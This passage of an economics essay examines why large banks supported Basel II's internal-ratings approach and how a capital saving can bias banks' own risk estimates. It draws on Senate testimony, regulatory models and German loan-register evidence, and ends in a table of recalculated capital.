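Tarullo (2006), in *Prepared Statement of Daniel K. Tarullo*, told the Senate Banking Committee that large banks as a group had not been proponents of the advanced IRB approach. In his account, the Basel Committee had turned down their request to use full models because it doubted the data and saw no good way to validate the results. It then built what was in effect its own new credit risk model. Many banks criticised each version, often severely, and for three years the Basel Committee was mostly on the defensive and kept changing its proposal.

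Tarullo said the banks' attitude seems to have shifted only when those changes made sizeable reductions in required capital likely. Tarullo inferred from this timing that the banks did not think the approach a very good way to assess risk but would adopt it if it reduced their requirements substantially. Tarullo acknowledged that they "certainly never stated their position as such", and did not blame them, since any company can be expected to seek lighter obligations in pursuit of profit. In testimony the previous November, Tarullo (2005) had already referred to institutions that prepared for Basel II "in anticipation of substantial reductions in their capital requirements".

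The timing of the banks' support partly fits the results of the impact studies. The formula of January 2001 would have raised capital requirements for many banks, the Committee softened it that November, and in 2003 US banks reported that they expected their requirements to fall. But the IIF, the banks' main lobby, had welcomed the advanced approach early in 2001, before any official study had shown a saving. Banks may have made their own estimates by then, but Tarullo's "only" is too strong for the IIF.

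The change also has an innocent explanation. Tarullo conceded that some of the banks' complaints had merit, and the Committee had acted on many of them. The January 2001 formula had set especially high charges for loans to weak borrowers. A bank might have objected because the charge was inaccurate or because it was expensive, and would have welcomed the lower one either way.

William Isaac, a consultant and former chairman of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), gave a similar account at the same hearing. In *Testimony of William M. Isaac*, Isaac (2006) said that Basel II had begun as a plan to improve risk management while keeping capital at broadly the same level, but had somehow turned into an expectation that large banks would get "the carrot of reduced capital in exchange for developing the models". His remark carries some weight because he had met a number of the banks,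 but it does not show that the incentive was their idea. The Basel Committee had itself promised a capital incentive in 2001, so a bank that expected one was relying on what its regulators had said.

The closest thing to an admission came from unnamed bankers. American Banker's *Basel II* (2006) reported their argument that the US version, which limited how far capital could fall, was "all stick and no carrot" because banks would spend heavily on new systems without getting lower capital in return. This is the bargain Tarullo described, though here it comes from a reporter's paraphrase. It is better evidence of what bankers thought they had lost by 2006 than of why they had come to support internal ratings several years earlier.

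### The reasons the banks gave

James Garnett, who was responsible for Basel II at Citigroup, spoke for the American Bankers Association at the hearing. The Senate Banking Committee's transcript, *An Update on the New Basel Capital Accord* (2009), records that the chairman, Richard Shelby, asked what benefits banks had expected from Basel II and, if these included capital reductions, how large the reductions had to be. Garnett named consistent rules across countries, the use of banks' internal systems and, above all, capital aligned with risk. He gave no figure and said he did not think there had been any expectation of lower capital "at the outset".

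That answer is compatible with Tarullo's account, in which the change of attitude came years after the outset. It fits less well with Lall's, in which large banks sought lower capital from the start.

Kathleen Marinangel, who ran a small savings bank in Illinois, defended the saving openly. She told the senators that lower requirements would let her make more loans to small businesses, and that the falls in requirements in the US impact study had not surprised her. Citigroup had more reason to be careful, because it was speaking to senators who had just said that the largest banks did not have too much capital.

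The argument for matching capital to risk is serious, given how banks had got round Basel I's flat charge. Garnett (2006), in *Testimony of Jim Garnett*, also warned that a bank forced to hold more capital than its risks justify, a requirement the written testimony calls a "regulatory tax", will look for riskier assets to earn an acceptable return on the excess. But a bank that believes the old rules require it to hold too much capital will expect to hold less under rules that match capital to risk. Its support for the principle is therefore little evidence of its motive until it faces a case where the principle would cost it money.

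Recessions are such a case, and the banks did accept the principle there. In a joint letter to US regulators, Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase, Wachovia and Washington Mutual (2007) wrote that their capital requirement would rise by an average of 23% between good times and a downturn, to 12.5% above the Basel I level. This implies a requirement roughly 9% below Basel I in good times. Over the whole cycle, the banks would need less capital than under Basel I as long as good years outnumbered bad ones by more than about three to two. They were therefore accepting a higher requirement in recessions under a rule they could expect to save them money on average.

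In a letter to regulators, JPMorgan Chase's chief financial officer, Cavanagh (2007), wrote that the bank had "fully and consistently supported the goals" of Basel II and was investing heavily in it. The letter's summary contains seven requests about how to calculate capital for particular risks, all of which would tend to reduce required capital or avoid an addition to it. For example, the bank wanted the international formula for loans to small businesses, which requires less capital than the US version. It opposed a US function for converting average losses into recession losses, on the ground that this would overstate losses on well-secured loans. It also wanted regulators to drop a charge on buildings and other fixed assets. Companies usually write to regulators about charges they find too high, so the pattern is weak evidence by itself. Still, a bank that cared only about accuracy might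 also have pointed out a rule that set its capital too low.

Another argument was that banks could use one system for both business and regulation. Cavanagh saw using a bank's own risk estimates as a step towards this. Garnett complained that the US additions would force banks to run two systems, one to report to regulators and a better one to manage the bank. Tarullo thought they would have to run two anyway, because regulators set the formula and it took no account of a bank's particular mix of business. A bank could reuse its PDs and LGDs, but it still needed its own model to see how its risks combined. The IRB approach therefore offered at most part of the convenience banks had hoped for in 1998.

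In 2006 and 2007 they complained most forcefully about foreign competition. US banks would face a leverage ratio, tighter limits during the transition and a possible revision of the rules if total required capital fell too far, while most of their foreign rivals would face milder versions of these measures or none at all. American Banker's *4 Big Banks Detail Basel Objections* described a memo in which the same four banks told senators that the leverage ratio would make them more attractive targets for foreign buyers. They also feared that US investment banks, which had a different regulator, might get the easier international version of the rules.

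Regulators and senators were not convinced. Paul Sarbanes, the committee's senior Democrat, pointed out that US banks already held more capital than foreign banks and earned more. He asked whether any regulator present thought the higher requirements had put US banks at a serious disadvantage, and Sheila Bair, who chaired the FDIC, said no.

The banks' complaint about foreign rivals was also about capital, because they feared those rivals would need less of it. Regulators could have restored parity by making foreign banks hold more, and Bair proposed doing so through an international leverage ratio. Shelby asked Garnett whether he would support it as an answer to the competitive problem. Garnett replied that the idea was very new and that he had not been able to consult the association's members. More than four months later, the four banks called the US leverage ratio fundamentally inconsistent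 with Basel II and urged regulators to review whether it was still needed. They did not ask for foreign banks to have one too. They may have objected to the ratio because it ignores risk, as they said, but a wish for equal treatment cannot have been their whole reason.

### The request for the simpler method

Several years before 2006, US regulators decided to make the advanced approach compulsory for the largest banks and to offer no other Basel II method. In March 2006 the Federal Reserve released a draft rule that limited how far required capital could fall. That summer Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase, Wachovia and Washington Mutual wrote to the regulators asking them to let US banks use the standardised approach instead. The American Bankers Association backed the request, according to *ABA backs use of Basel II standardised approach in US*. The regulators were divided. John Dugan, the Comptroller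 of the Currency, and Ben Bernanke, the Federal Reserve's chairman, wanted to keep the advanced approach compulsory, while Bair and John Reich of the Office of Thrift Supervision were open to letting banks choose.

Tarullo took the request as confirmation. The banks had counted on large capital reductions, and when the limits put these in doubt, they "quite rationally" looked at a method that would save less capital but was much cheaper to run. The order of events supports this. The banks had known for years that the advanced approach would be expensive and compulsory, but they made their joint request only after regulators had limited the capital saving.

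Isaac understood that each of the banks he had met had spent between $100 million and $300 million trying to build the advanced systems. For a bank whose old capital requirement was $10 billion, a 15.5% cut, the combined result of the US study, would save about $124 million a year, assuming as before that equity costs 12% a year and debt 4%. That saving would cover the cost of the systems in roughly ten months to two and a half years. If regulators held the cut to 5%, as they proposed to do in the first year, the bank would save $40 million a year and need two and a half to seven and a half years to recover the cost. The limit was due to loosen later, so the true delay would have been shorter, but the saving was small enough that limiting it could change a bank's decision to build the systems.

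The calculation also shows why the effect of the capital saving is hard to separate from the effect of cost. A bank choosing between methods weighs the saving against the cost, and will change its mind if the saving shrinks or the cost grows. In 2006, US regulators proposed a draft that both limited the fall in capital and added requirements that were not in the international version. Under one of these, a bank that sold some of a borrower's loans at a credit-related loss of 5% or more would have had to treat everything else the borrower owed it as in default. Banks already using the international version abroad would have had to keep a second set of definitions and calculations at home. Garnett gave this as one of two reasons for the request, and said the changes would cost the industry millions of dollars.

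Garnett's other reason was competition inside the United States. Between 12 and 20 banks would move to risk-sensitive rules while thousands stayed on Basel I, and the large banks had realised "a little bit late" that this would put the others at a disadvantage. Large banks don't usually worry about smaller rivals, so this reason makes more sense as politics. Small banks and their supporters in Congress were holding up the whole project, and letting every bank choose its method would have calmed them.

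Tarullo also assumes that a bank asking for the standardised approach was giving up most of its capital saving, which is doubtful for some banks. Basel II's standardised approach gives a well-secured home mortgage a risk weight of 35%, compared with 50% under Basel I, which lowers the capital for that loan by 30%. Ignoring the leverage ratio and any new charge for operational risk, Washington Mutual, which was mainly a mortgage lender, might have saved more under the standardised approach than under an advanced approach with limits. Such a bank could have asked for the standardised approach to save capital, even if it did not care about the cost of systems.

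Of the banks' stated reasons, the request fits worst with the one they put first, matching capital to risk. The standardised approach is far less sensitive to risk than the advanced one, yet Garnett suggested in testimony that it might offer the largest banks an appropriate balance between risk sensitivity and the burden of compliance. But in American Banker's *Bankers Maintain Criticisms of U.S. Version of Basel II*, an executive of the Cleveland bank KeyCorp called the standardised approach "objectively speaking, inadequate" for the complex products that large banks held. If matching capital to risk had been the overriding aim of Citigroup and the other three, they would probably have said something similar. They were evidently prepared to give up some risk sensitivity for lower costs or an easier requirement.

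### Continued support for the advanced approach

The four banks opened their February 2007 letter by reiterating their support for the advanced approach. Most of the letter is about removing the US limits and bringing the rule into line with the international agreement, and the standardised option comes last among the recommendations. If the banks had worried mainly about the cost of systems, they would surely have put the cheaper method first. The order suggests that they most wanted the advanced approach with its full capital saving, and that the standardised approach was a fallback.

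The four banks' request for a choice may also have been a bargaining tactic. It committed them to nothing and put pressure on the Federal Reserve, which badly wanted them to use the advanced approach. The sources do not show whether any of the four would have switched to the simpler method. A bank that had already spent $200 million could not recover the money by switching, so it would have compared only future costs and savings.

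Letters to regulators are poor evidence of what a bank believes, because the banks were writing to the agencies that examined them and would decide whether to approve their systems. Isaac thought that many other large banks also wanted the standardised option but were reluctant to say so because they feared how regulators would react. American Banker reported that by March 2007 an overwhelming number of large banks were openly asking for it, which suggests that Isaac was right. Banks' statements of support for the advanced approach are, for the same reason, poor evidence that they preferred it.

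Bank of America is the best counterexample. It faced the same limits on the capital saving as the other banks, and it also thought that banks should have a choice. But it wrote that a bank of its size was expected to use methods suited to its complexity, and that it was committed to adopting the advanced approach as soon as possible. The limited saving may have been enough for it, or it may have had other reasons, such as its standing with supervisors or the systems it had already built.

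In the end, regulators did not let the largest banks choose. The final US rule of December 2007 made the advanced approach compulsory for a group that the Congressional Research Service's *Basel II in the United States* put at 11 banks. The regulators then proposed a standardised option only for other banks, according to *Risk-Based Capital* (GAO, 2008), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office. So nobody found out which method Citigroup or Washington Mutual would have picked, though their choice would have been much better evidence than a letter.

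### Lobbying and the final rule

Lall infers the banks' motive from how Basel II turned out. Lall argues that even a tiny cut in required capital can be worth billions of dollars to a bank with a very large balance sheet. Large banks had connections on the Committee, learned of its plans early and made their case before anyone else. Small banks got involved after the January 2001 draft. By then, an official of an American community bankers' association told Lall, the modelling approach "was already set in stone". The final rules favoured large banks, and Lall concludes that large banks had manipulated them to get that result.

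Part of Lall's account is well supported, since the IIF did lobby early and had unusual access, and the Committee did move from outside ratings towards internal ones. But Lall treats Basel II's internal ratings as what the IIF had asked for, although the Committee had refused the banks' full models and written its own formula. The proposal that followed also raised large banks' capital requirement by 14% under the foundation version, which would be unlikely if they had controlled the process by mid-2000. At that stage they had won recognition for their ratings but not yet a generous formula.

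*Transnational regulatory capture?* (Young, 2012) draws on archives and interviews with people who took part in making Basel II. Kevin Young found that lobbyists had unprecedented access to the policymakers, but that access did not always bring influence. When lobbyists did have influence, they sometimes made the rules stricter. His earlier thesis, *Private sector influence and the international political economy of banking regulation* (Young, 2010), compared lobbying campaigns at the international level and in five countries. Success depended heavily on whether businesses disagreed among themselves, and no single condition was enough for a campaign to succeed.

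Young was studying influence, so these findings do not show why banks supported internal ratings. They do make it harder to infer the banks' wishes from the final rule. If lobbying sometimes failed and sometimes led to tighter rules, then a rule that saves large banks money may reflect the regulators' aims as much as the banks', since the regulators had announced in 2001 that they wanted a capital incentive. A bank that gains from a rule may also have supported it for other reasons.

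The better evidence of motive is how the banks behaved when the saving was under threat. They fought the limits on it harder than almost anything else in the US proposal, did not take up the suggestion that foreign banks should face the same leverage ratio, and were willing to consider a cruder measure of risk. This behavior is hard to explain unless the saving mattered a great deal to them. Tarullo's stronger claim, that large banks would not have accepted the IRB approach without the saving, is plausible for the four that asked for an alternative and doubtful for Bank of America. His claim remains an inference, because the costs changed at the same time as the saving and no bank got to choose. Whether the saving was essential or only important may not have mattered much for the regulators' purposes, because they had offered a reward for adopting internal ratings and most of the banks behaved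 as if they expected to receive it.

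## Why would a capital saving bias a bank's own risk estimates?

A saving of this size gives a bank a reason to prefer low risk estimates, but the bank still has to produce them and get its supervisor to accept them. It can do this in three ways, only one of which involves lying.

### Three ways to need less capital

The crudest form of bias is deliberate understatement. A bank might believe that about 1% of the companies in a grade will default each year but report a probability of default (PD) of 0.5%. Someone has to falsify the records or invent a justification, and an old email or a former employee may later reveal the bank's actual estimate.

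A bank can also choose the most favourable of several permitted methods or data periods. Suppose the average yearly default rate among companies in a grade was 1% over the past ten years, but 1.5% in the first five and 0.5% in the last five. The 2004 agreement required at least five years of data, and more only if the older records were still relevant. The bank could report 0.5% if it could argue, perhaps correctly, that its lending had changed since the first five years.

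A bank can introduce this bias without being dishonest. Suppose it tries four reasonable methods of estimating a PD whose true value is 1%. Each method is right on average, and their errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.25 percentage points. If the bank always adopts the lowest result, the PD it reports will average about 0.74%, and required capital on a €100 million loan will fall from €7.4 million to about €6.6 million. A similar bias arises if analysts recheck every estimate that looks expensively high but accept the low ones without rechecking.

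Finally, a bank can report every estimate accurately and move into assets whose risk the formula understates. The formula relies on an assumption about how closely a company's fortunes follow the economy. Two loans with the same PD, loss given default (LGD) and maturity therefore need the same capital, even if the second borrower would fail only in a deep recession, when many others fail too. Investors usually want more interest on the second loan, so the bank earns more without needing more capital. Banks had already moved into assets whose risk the rules understated under Basel I. As Ward (2002) argued in *The Supervisory Approach*, the temptation to do so grows with the gap between the regulator's measure of risk and the bank's own.

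A favourable choice of method is the hardest of these to punish. To punish a lie, a supervisor needs evidence that the bank believed one number and reported another. A bank that picks a lenient method may sincerely believe its number, and its supervisor has probably approved the method. The supervisor can withdraw that approval, but this only stops future savings. Buying underpriced risks breaks no rule either, but regulators can see which assets are growing and raise the charge on them. To recognise a lenient estimate, they need to know roughly what the right one is.

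### The price of getting caught

If a bank considers only the money, understating pays when:

```
yearly saving  >  yearly chance of detection × penalty
```

For a loan book of €100 billion rather than the single loan in the earlier example, reporting a PD of 0.5% instead of the true 1% lowers required capital by about €1.8 billion, from €7.4 billion to €5.6 billion. If equity again costs the bank 8 percentage points a year more than debt, the saving is about €145 million a year. If the supervisor has a 5% chance of discovering the understatement in any year, the penalty must exceed €2.9 billion to make the understatement unprofitable, because the bank would save that much in the twenty years it would take, on average, to be discovered.

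The 8-point difference is an assumption, and economists who think equity is much cheaper than banks suppose would use a lower figure. With a difference of 2 points, the saving is €36 million a year, and the penalty has to exceed about €730 million to outweigh it. That is still a large fine for halving an estimate of something nobody can observe directly. If the supervisor has approved a lenient method, the penalty for using it is close to zero, so almost any saving is enough to favour it.

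Supervisors can also raise the chance of detection by focusing audits on banks that report low risk, because a risky bank gains by claiming to be safe. *Auditing and Bank Capital Regulation* (2004) reaches this conclusion in a formal model, in which supervisors audit the banks with the least capital most intensively, even though these are the safe ones if every bank has reported truthfully.

### Penalties that a bank cannot pay

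*Why 'Basel II' may need a leverage ratio restriction* (Blum, 2008) models a supervisor with limited power to identify or punish dishonest banks. Banks are either safe or risky, and each knows its own type. The supervisor sees only what a bank reports and requires less capital if the bank reports low risk, so a risky bank is tempted to claim that it is safe.

Limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose no more than they have invested, strengthens the temptation. Suppose the loan book in the example loses €7 billion. If the bank has €7.4 billion of capital, its shareholders bear the whole loss. If it understated its risk and has only €5.6 billion, they lose that and leave the other €1.4 billion to depositors or the state. Limited liability also restricts the penalty that can be collected. After a loss of €4 billion, the bank that understated its risk has €1.6 billion left and cannot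 pay a €2.9 billion fine.

Blum's remedy is a leverage ratio, which requires some capital whatever risk the bank reports. The extra capital gives shareholders more to lose and leaves the bank with something for the supervisor to take. Suppose a deliberately strict rule requires the bank in the example to hold at least €7 billion against these loans. After the €4 billion loss it still has €3 billion, enough to pay the fine. Understating the PD also now saves only about €0.4 billion of capital. *Optimal Bank Capital Requirements* (Berardi and Marcelletti, 2017) describes the ratio in this model as a stand-in for the penalty, which has to be higher the weaker the supervisor is.

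Blum's conclusion depends on there being only two types of bank. A very risky bank may want to pass for a moderately risky one, and a leverage ratio that binds only the safest banks would not stop it. The ratio can also lead banks that specialised in low-risk loans to add high-risk ones, as in Kiema and Jokivuolle (2011), *Leverage ratio requirement, credit allocation and bank stability*. If the supposedly low-risk loans are much riskier than the rules assume, a 3% ratio might even make banks less stable.

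Berardi and Marcelletti argue that risk-weighted requirements backed by fines for misconduct can work without a leverage ratio. But they impose truthful reporting when they solve their model, which assumes away much of the problem Blum was trying to address.

### Making the bank bet on its own estimate

*Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation* (Colliard, 2015) models a regulator who cannot see a bank's true risk but can later see how many borrowers default. Only the bank knows which of many possible risk models is correct, and it reports one of them to the regulator. Reporting the wrong model hurts the bank, since persuading the supervisor takes time and the wrong model may lead to bad decisions.

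In Colliard's model, the bank has a fixed amount of equity, so it uses a lower capital requirement to lend more. With €7.4 billion of equity, the bank in the example could lend €100 billion at a PD of 1%, but about €133 billion if it reported 0.5%. The bank can also choose to stay on the standardised approach. The regulator therefore has to leave it at least as well off with internal models as it would be under that approach, which limits how harsh the rules for internal models can be.

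Colliard's solution makes the earnings of a bank that reports low risk depend on its later defaults. Suppose a safe bank has a 90% chance of a year with few defaults, and a risky bank a 60% chance. On the standardised approach, the safe bank would earn €100 million and the risky one €80 million. The regulator lets any bank that reports low risk keep €111 million if there are few defaults and nothing if there are many. A bank that reports high risk keeps €80 million either way. The safe bank still expects to earn €100 million. A risky bank that reported low risk would expect only €67 million, so it reports truthfully and keeps €80 million.

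The bet works less well when the two banks' prospects are similar. If the risky bank had an 85% chance of few defaults, posing as safe would bring in €94 million on average. The bank would then report honestly only if misreporting cost it at least €14 million.

The penalty depends on results, so the regulator doesn't have to prove what the bank believed. In principle, this deals with lenient choices of method as well as lies. The penalty also takes money from honest banks that are unlucky, and the higher payment in good years is meant to compensate them. In the model in *Banks Next Top Model* (2022), a more risk-averse bank needs a smaller penalty.

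Regulators have used a mild version of this idea for market risk since 1996. If a bank's trading losses exceed its own daily estimate too often, regulators raise its capital requirement by up to a third. For the loan book above, an increase of a third would raise the understated requirement from €5.6 billion to €7.4 billion, which is what an honest bank would have needed.

Colliard points out that credit risk is much harder to check because the estimates usually cover the year ahead and data are scarce. Under the Basel formula's own assumptions, a large group of similar companies with a true PD of 1% will have a default rate of 0.5% or less in about half of all years, because a few terrible years pull up the average. A bank that reported 0.5% would look accurate or even cautious in those years. Good years also tend to come together, so several in a row are only weak evidence that the bank's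 estimate is right.

Rare disasters are a still bigger problem. Two risk models may give similar estimates for ordinary years and differ only on how bad the worst year could be. By the time losses show that a bank's model was too optimistic, the bank has failed and has no money left to pay a penalty. Colliard finds three possible solutions, all unattractive. The government can rescue failing banks that had reported high risk and let those that had reported low risk fail. It can require so much capital that even banks with overly optimistic models survive long enough to pay the penalty. Or it can let high-risk banks earn more as a reward for admitting their risk.

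If the regulator cannot use penalties, Colliard's best available rule makes required capital respond less to the bank's report. In the loan-book example, a rule that moved capital by half as much would cut the saving from €145 million a year to about €73 million. The requirement would also be less accurate, because banks that really are safe would get a smaller reduction in required capital.

Colliard is more sceptical of leverage ratios than Blum is. A leverage ratio makes safe banks lend less, which raises loan rates. Lending then becomes more profitable for riskier banks, giving them more reason to choose optimistic models. This result depends on how loan markets respond, which Colliard's model simplifies a good deal. The model still offers a useful test of whether banks choose their risk models strategically. If they do, more of them should pick optimistic ones when demand for loans rises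 or capital rules tighten, whereas honest modelling errors should not vary with either.

The later, published version, *Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation* (2019), focuses more on supervisors. Audits discourage optimistic models but are costly, so the best capital requirement is again less sensitive to risk than it would ideally be. A national supervisor may also prefer a different level of capital from the one set internationally, in which case its best policy is to tolerate biased models. The supervisor therefore partly chooses the chance of detection in the calculation above.

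### A reason not to find out

Blum and Colliard both assume that the bank knows its true risk. In *Regulating a Model* (2017), Yaron Leitner, of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, and Bilge Yilmaz, of the Wharton School, instead study a bank that has to build models to learn its risk. The bank can build several models and choose which to show the regulator. The regulator cannot tell the bank which models to build, but it decides in advance how closely to monitor the bank, and so how likely it is to discover the models it wasn't shown.

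Their example is a project that costs $1 and returns either $2 or nothing. There are four equally likely situations, and the bank owes $1 to lenders. The table gives the project's expected profit for everyone together and for shareholders alone, who pass some of the losses on to lenders:

| | Situation 1 | Situation 2 | Situation 3 | Situation 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 10% | 40% | 40% | 80% |
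| Expected profit, everyone | −$0.80 | −$0.20 | −$0.20 | +$0.60 |
| Expected profit, shareholders | −$0.17 | +$0.22 | −$0.08 | +$0.60 |

The regulator wants the bank to invest only in situation 4, while shareholders also want it to invest in situation 2. The bank can build a detailed model that identifies the situation exactly, or a crude one that only tells situation 1 apart from the other three.

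If the regulator sees everything, a detailed model gets the bank permission to invest only in situation 4, which is worth $0.15 to shareholders on average. With the crude model, the regulator knows only that the situation is 2, 3 or 4, and it allows the project because the average across those three is profitable. Shareholders then expect $0.185, so the bank builds only the crude model. It also invests in situation 3, which is bad for everyone, because the crude model can't distinguish it from situations 2 and 4. The average gain to everyone is $0.05.

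If the regulator looks only at what the bank chooses to show, the bank builds both models and shows the crude one. The bank gets the same permission but uses the detailed model to avoid situation 3. The average gain to everyone doubles to $0.10. The regulator therefore does better by letting the bank keep one model private, even though monitoring costs nothing.

The result reverses if the bank owes only $0.80. Its shareholders can then pass on less of any loss, and the detailed model is worth more to them even when the regulator will see it. The regulator should look at everything, and the gain to everyone is $0.15. In the general model, full monitoring is best when the bank gains either a lot or very little from better information, and lighter monitoring can be best when the gain is moderate.

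Leitner and Yilmaz apply the same reasoning to capital, replacing permission to invest with permission to hold less capital. They also consider a penalty for knowingly making a bad investment, and note that it could lead the bank to learn less so that less can be held against it. A fine that depends on proof of what the bank knew has the same weakness. It discourages the bank from deliberately understating risk, but also makes it safer for the bank not to run a test that might produce a high risk estimate.

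The case for lighter monitoring is fragile, however. The regulator must be able to commit to not looking, which is hard after a scandal. The result also depends on the models grouping only neighbouring situations, so that they cannot combine good and bad ones while leaving out those in between. And a large lender that doesn't know which borrowers will default will lose money on its loans, so it may have enough reason to build good models even when the regulator sees them all.

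### What a low estimate costs the bank

Basel II tried to use that last point. Under the 2004 agreement, banks had to make their ratings and estimates an essential part of approving loans and managing risk, and regulators would not accept a system built only to calculate capital. Supervisors call this the use test. If a bank also sets its interest rates from an understated probability of default, it charges borrowers too little and loses money on them.

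The table compares that loss with the capital saving for three understatements on a €100 billion book. It assumes the bank leaves the whole difference in expected loss out of its loan prices, and that equity again costs 8 percentage points more than debt.

| Understatement | Capital saving a year | Expected loss missing from loan prices a year |
|---|---|---|
| PD of 0.5% instead of 1% | €145 million | €225 million |
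| PD of 0.05% instead of 0.10% | €64 million | €23 million |
| LGD of 30% instead of 45%, with a PD of 1% | €197 million | €150 million |

In the first case, the use test deters false estimates without any fine, because the bank loses more on its loans than it saves in capital. It fails in the other two. For very safe borrowers, expected losses are tiny but capital still responds strongly to the PD, so the bank saves more than it loses even if it believes its own false estimate. The same is true of the LGD in this example.

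A bank that understates a PD can also avoid most of the resulting mispricing. Basel II did not require banks to use exactly the same estimates for capital and for every internal purpose, since the price of a five-year loan depends on more than the chance of default in the first year. A loan officer can add a margin for risks that the official rating misses. The more freedom banks have to do this, the less money they lose by understating a PD, but removing that freedom would force them to price loans with worse information.

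Concern for its reputation can also discourage a bank from understating risk. Berardi and Marcelletti note that misconduct can hurt a bank's future sales and raise its funding costs, on top of any fine. These losses add to the penalty in the earlier condition, but only if someone discovers the understatement and regards it as misconduct. A bank that used an approved method risks little damage to its reputation. In the meantime, a low estimate improves its reputation by raising the ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets that investors see.

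The bank's owners also have future profits to protect, which they would lose if it failed. Ward calls this franchise value and treats it as the only thing that leads a bank to hold more capital than it otherwise would. A profitable bank may therefore hold well above the minimum, which makes a lower requirement worth less to it. Ward considers it unsafe to assume that franchise value outweighs the incentives to take too much risk, particularly at the biggest banks.

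## Did banks' estimates prove too low once capital depended on them?

German banks' estimates did prove too low. Between 2008 and 2012, companies with loans under the IRB approach defaulted at a rate of 2.6% a year, while their banks had predicted 1.8%. The same banks slightly overestimated defaults on loans for which capital requirements did not yet depend on their predictions. This is the most direct evidence of bias, but it comes from one country and concerns only the probability of default (PD). American studies found that banks disagree widely about identical loans, and that banks short of capital tend to report lower PDs than others. The studies did not compare those PDs with actual defaults, and at most of the American banks, capital requirements did not yet depend on the estimates.

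### Telling a low estimate from a safe loan

A researcher can check whether a low risk weight reflects safe borrowers or a low estimate by waiting to count the defaults, or by comparing the PDs that several banks assign to a company they all lend to. The second method works because a PD describes the company and not the loan. Loan contracts usually put a company in default on all its debts once it defaults on one, so every lender is estimating the same probability. This is less true of loss given default (LGD), since some banks are better than others at recovering money.

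Random errors largely cancel out across a bank's loans, so the concern is with banks whose estimates are consistently low. US regulators found some in their 2004 shared-loan test, before capital depended on the estimates. To attribute low estimates to the capital saving, a researcher therefore also has to show that estimates are lower where the saving is worth more, for instance at banks close to their minimum capital requirement.

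### German loans under two methods

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) uses the German central bank's register of large loans, which covers lending of €1.5 million or more to a single company. Of the 1,603 banks in the sample, 45 adopted the IRB approach after Germany introduced Basel II in 2007. These banks moved their loans in stages because a supervisor had to approve the models for each portfolio, such as loans to small companies, and the whole process could take five years. In the meantime, the same bank had some corporate loans whose capital depended on its PDs and others still under the standardised approach. It reported PDs for both because it needed to show that its models for the remaining loans worked.

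The table shows, in percentage points, how far actual default rates exceeded the banks' predictions. A minus sign means the banks predicted too many defaults. The figures for IRB loans in 2011 and 2012 follow from the other two columns.

| Year | IRB loans | Loans still under the standardised approach | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | +1.5 | −0.1 | 1.6 |
| 2009 | +1.0 | −0.4 | 1.4 |
| 2010 | +0.3 | −0.9 | 1.2 |
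| 2011 | +0.8 | −0.5 | 1.3 |
| 2012 | +0.6 | −0.4 | 1.0 |

A PD based on past experience will normally be too low in a recession and too high in a recovery. Germany had both in these years, and the PDs on IRB loans were too low throughout. But in 2010 they were only slightly too low, and most of the difference between the two groups came from overestimates on the other loans. Banks may have been extra careful with the PDs on those other loans because they were still seeking approval for the models. If so, the difference overstates the bias.

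The two groups might also contain different kinds of company, so Behn and colleagues compared the PDs for companies that had one loan of each kind, from different IRB banks, in the same year. The PD was 22 to 29% lower when it determined the bank's capital. The result held after they allowed for differences between banks, which they could do because each bank had both kinds of loan.

The order in which banks moved their portfolios may also have introduced error. A bank would want to start with the portfolios that had the lowest PDs, whether or not those PDs were right. But supervisors approved the best models first, and the IRB models were better at distinguishing companies that would default from those that would not. Better models should give more accurate PDs, so the order of approval should have made the bias harder to find.

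### Who reported low, and on which loans

Among IRB loans alone, banks with less capital reported lower PDs for the same company in the same year. PDs were well below actual default rates at banks with a capital ratio below 9.9%, and somewhat too high at banks with a ratio above 16.7%. Banks that earned more of their income from lending, and so had more to gain from a lower charge on loans, also reported lower PDs than banks with large investment banking businesses. These results matter because they don't depend on how supervisors chose which portfolios to approve first.

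Larger IRB banks understated PDs less than smaller ones did. Behn and colleagues had no firm expectation about the effect of size, because a large bank can afford more specialists to work on reducing its risk weights but can also reduce them in other ways, such as through its LGDs or its trading models.

When a company's loan moved from the standardised approach to the IRB approach, its PD did not change significantly, so the banks do not seem to have lowered PDs on existing loans. The problem lay more with new loans. Among IRB loans, those made in the twelve months after the reform had a shortfall about 0.8 percentage points larger in 2009, and 1 point larger in 2010, than those made in the twelve months before it. Loans still under the standardised approach showed no such difference, so a general decline in lending standards during 2007 is an unlikely explanation.

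Behn and colleagues suggest that banks left out unfavourable "soft" information, meaning a loan officer's impressions of, for example, the quality of a company's management. The bank could not change an approved model without permission, but someone still had to judge what to put into it. A generous first rating for a new loan would not have caught a supervisor's attention the way a sudden drop in an old customer's PD might have. Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud. The behaviour they describe is closer to the favourable choice of methods in the previous section than to deliberate lying.

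An even more innocent explanation is the winner's curse. Suppose five banks honestly estimate the PD of the same company, and the bank with the lowest estimate offers the best terms and gets the business. The register then records only that estimate. Basel II would have strengthened this effect, because a low PD now also reduced the capital the loan needed and let the bank offer a lower rate. The bank would understate its risk unintentionally, and mostly on new loans, as happened in Germany.

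Behn and colleagues reject this as the main explanation because of the interest rates banks charged. A bank that really thought a company was safe should have charged it less. Yet the average rate was 8.8% on IRB loans and 7.9% on the others, and when the same company had both kinds, the rate was higher on the IRB loan. This suggests that the banks knew about risks that their PDs did not reflect.

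The interest rates are the weakest part of the evidence, however. The register does not record them, so Behn and colleagues worked them out from repayment patterns and companies' total interest payments, which they could do for 11,759 observations, about 4% of the total. Rates also depend on bargaining power and on a company's other business with its bank. Investors would also want a higher rate on loans that tend to default together in a recession, even if the PD is accurate. Behn and colleagues checked for this and found that IRB loans defaulted more often than the others in both good and bad years, so this explanation is unlikely.

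### How much capital was missing

For a company with the median PD of 0.38%, correcting an understatement of 22 to 29% would raise the capital requirement by 12.5 to 17.5%. Behn and colleagues also made a much larger estimate. They divided the IRB loans into four equal groups by reported PD, and recalculated the capital for each group from its actual default rate:

| Reported PD | Actual default rate as a multiple of the PD | Capital per €100 of unsecured loans, from reported PDs | Capital per €100, from actual defaults |
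|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about 0.1% | Almost 10 | €1.9 | €6.1 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.9 | €7.8 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.7 | €9.4 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.5 | €14.3 |

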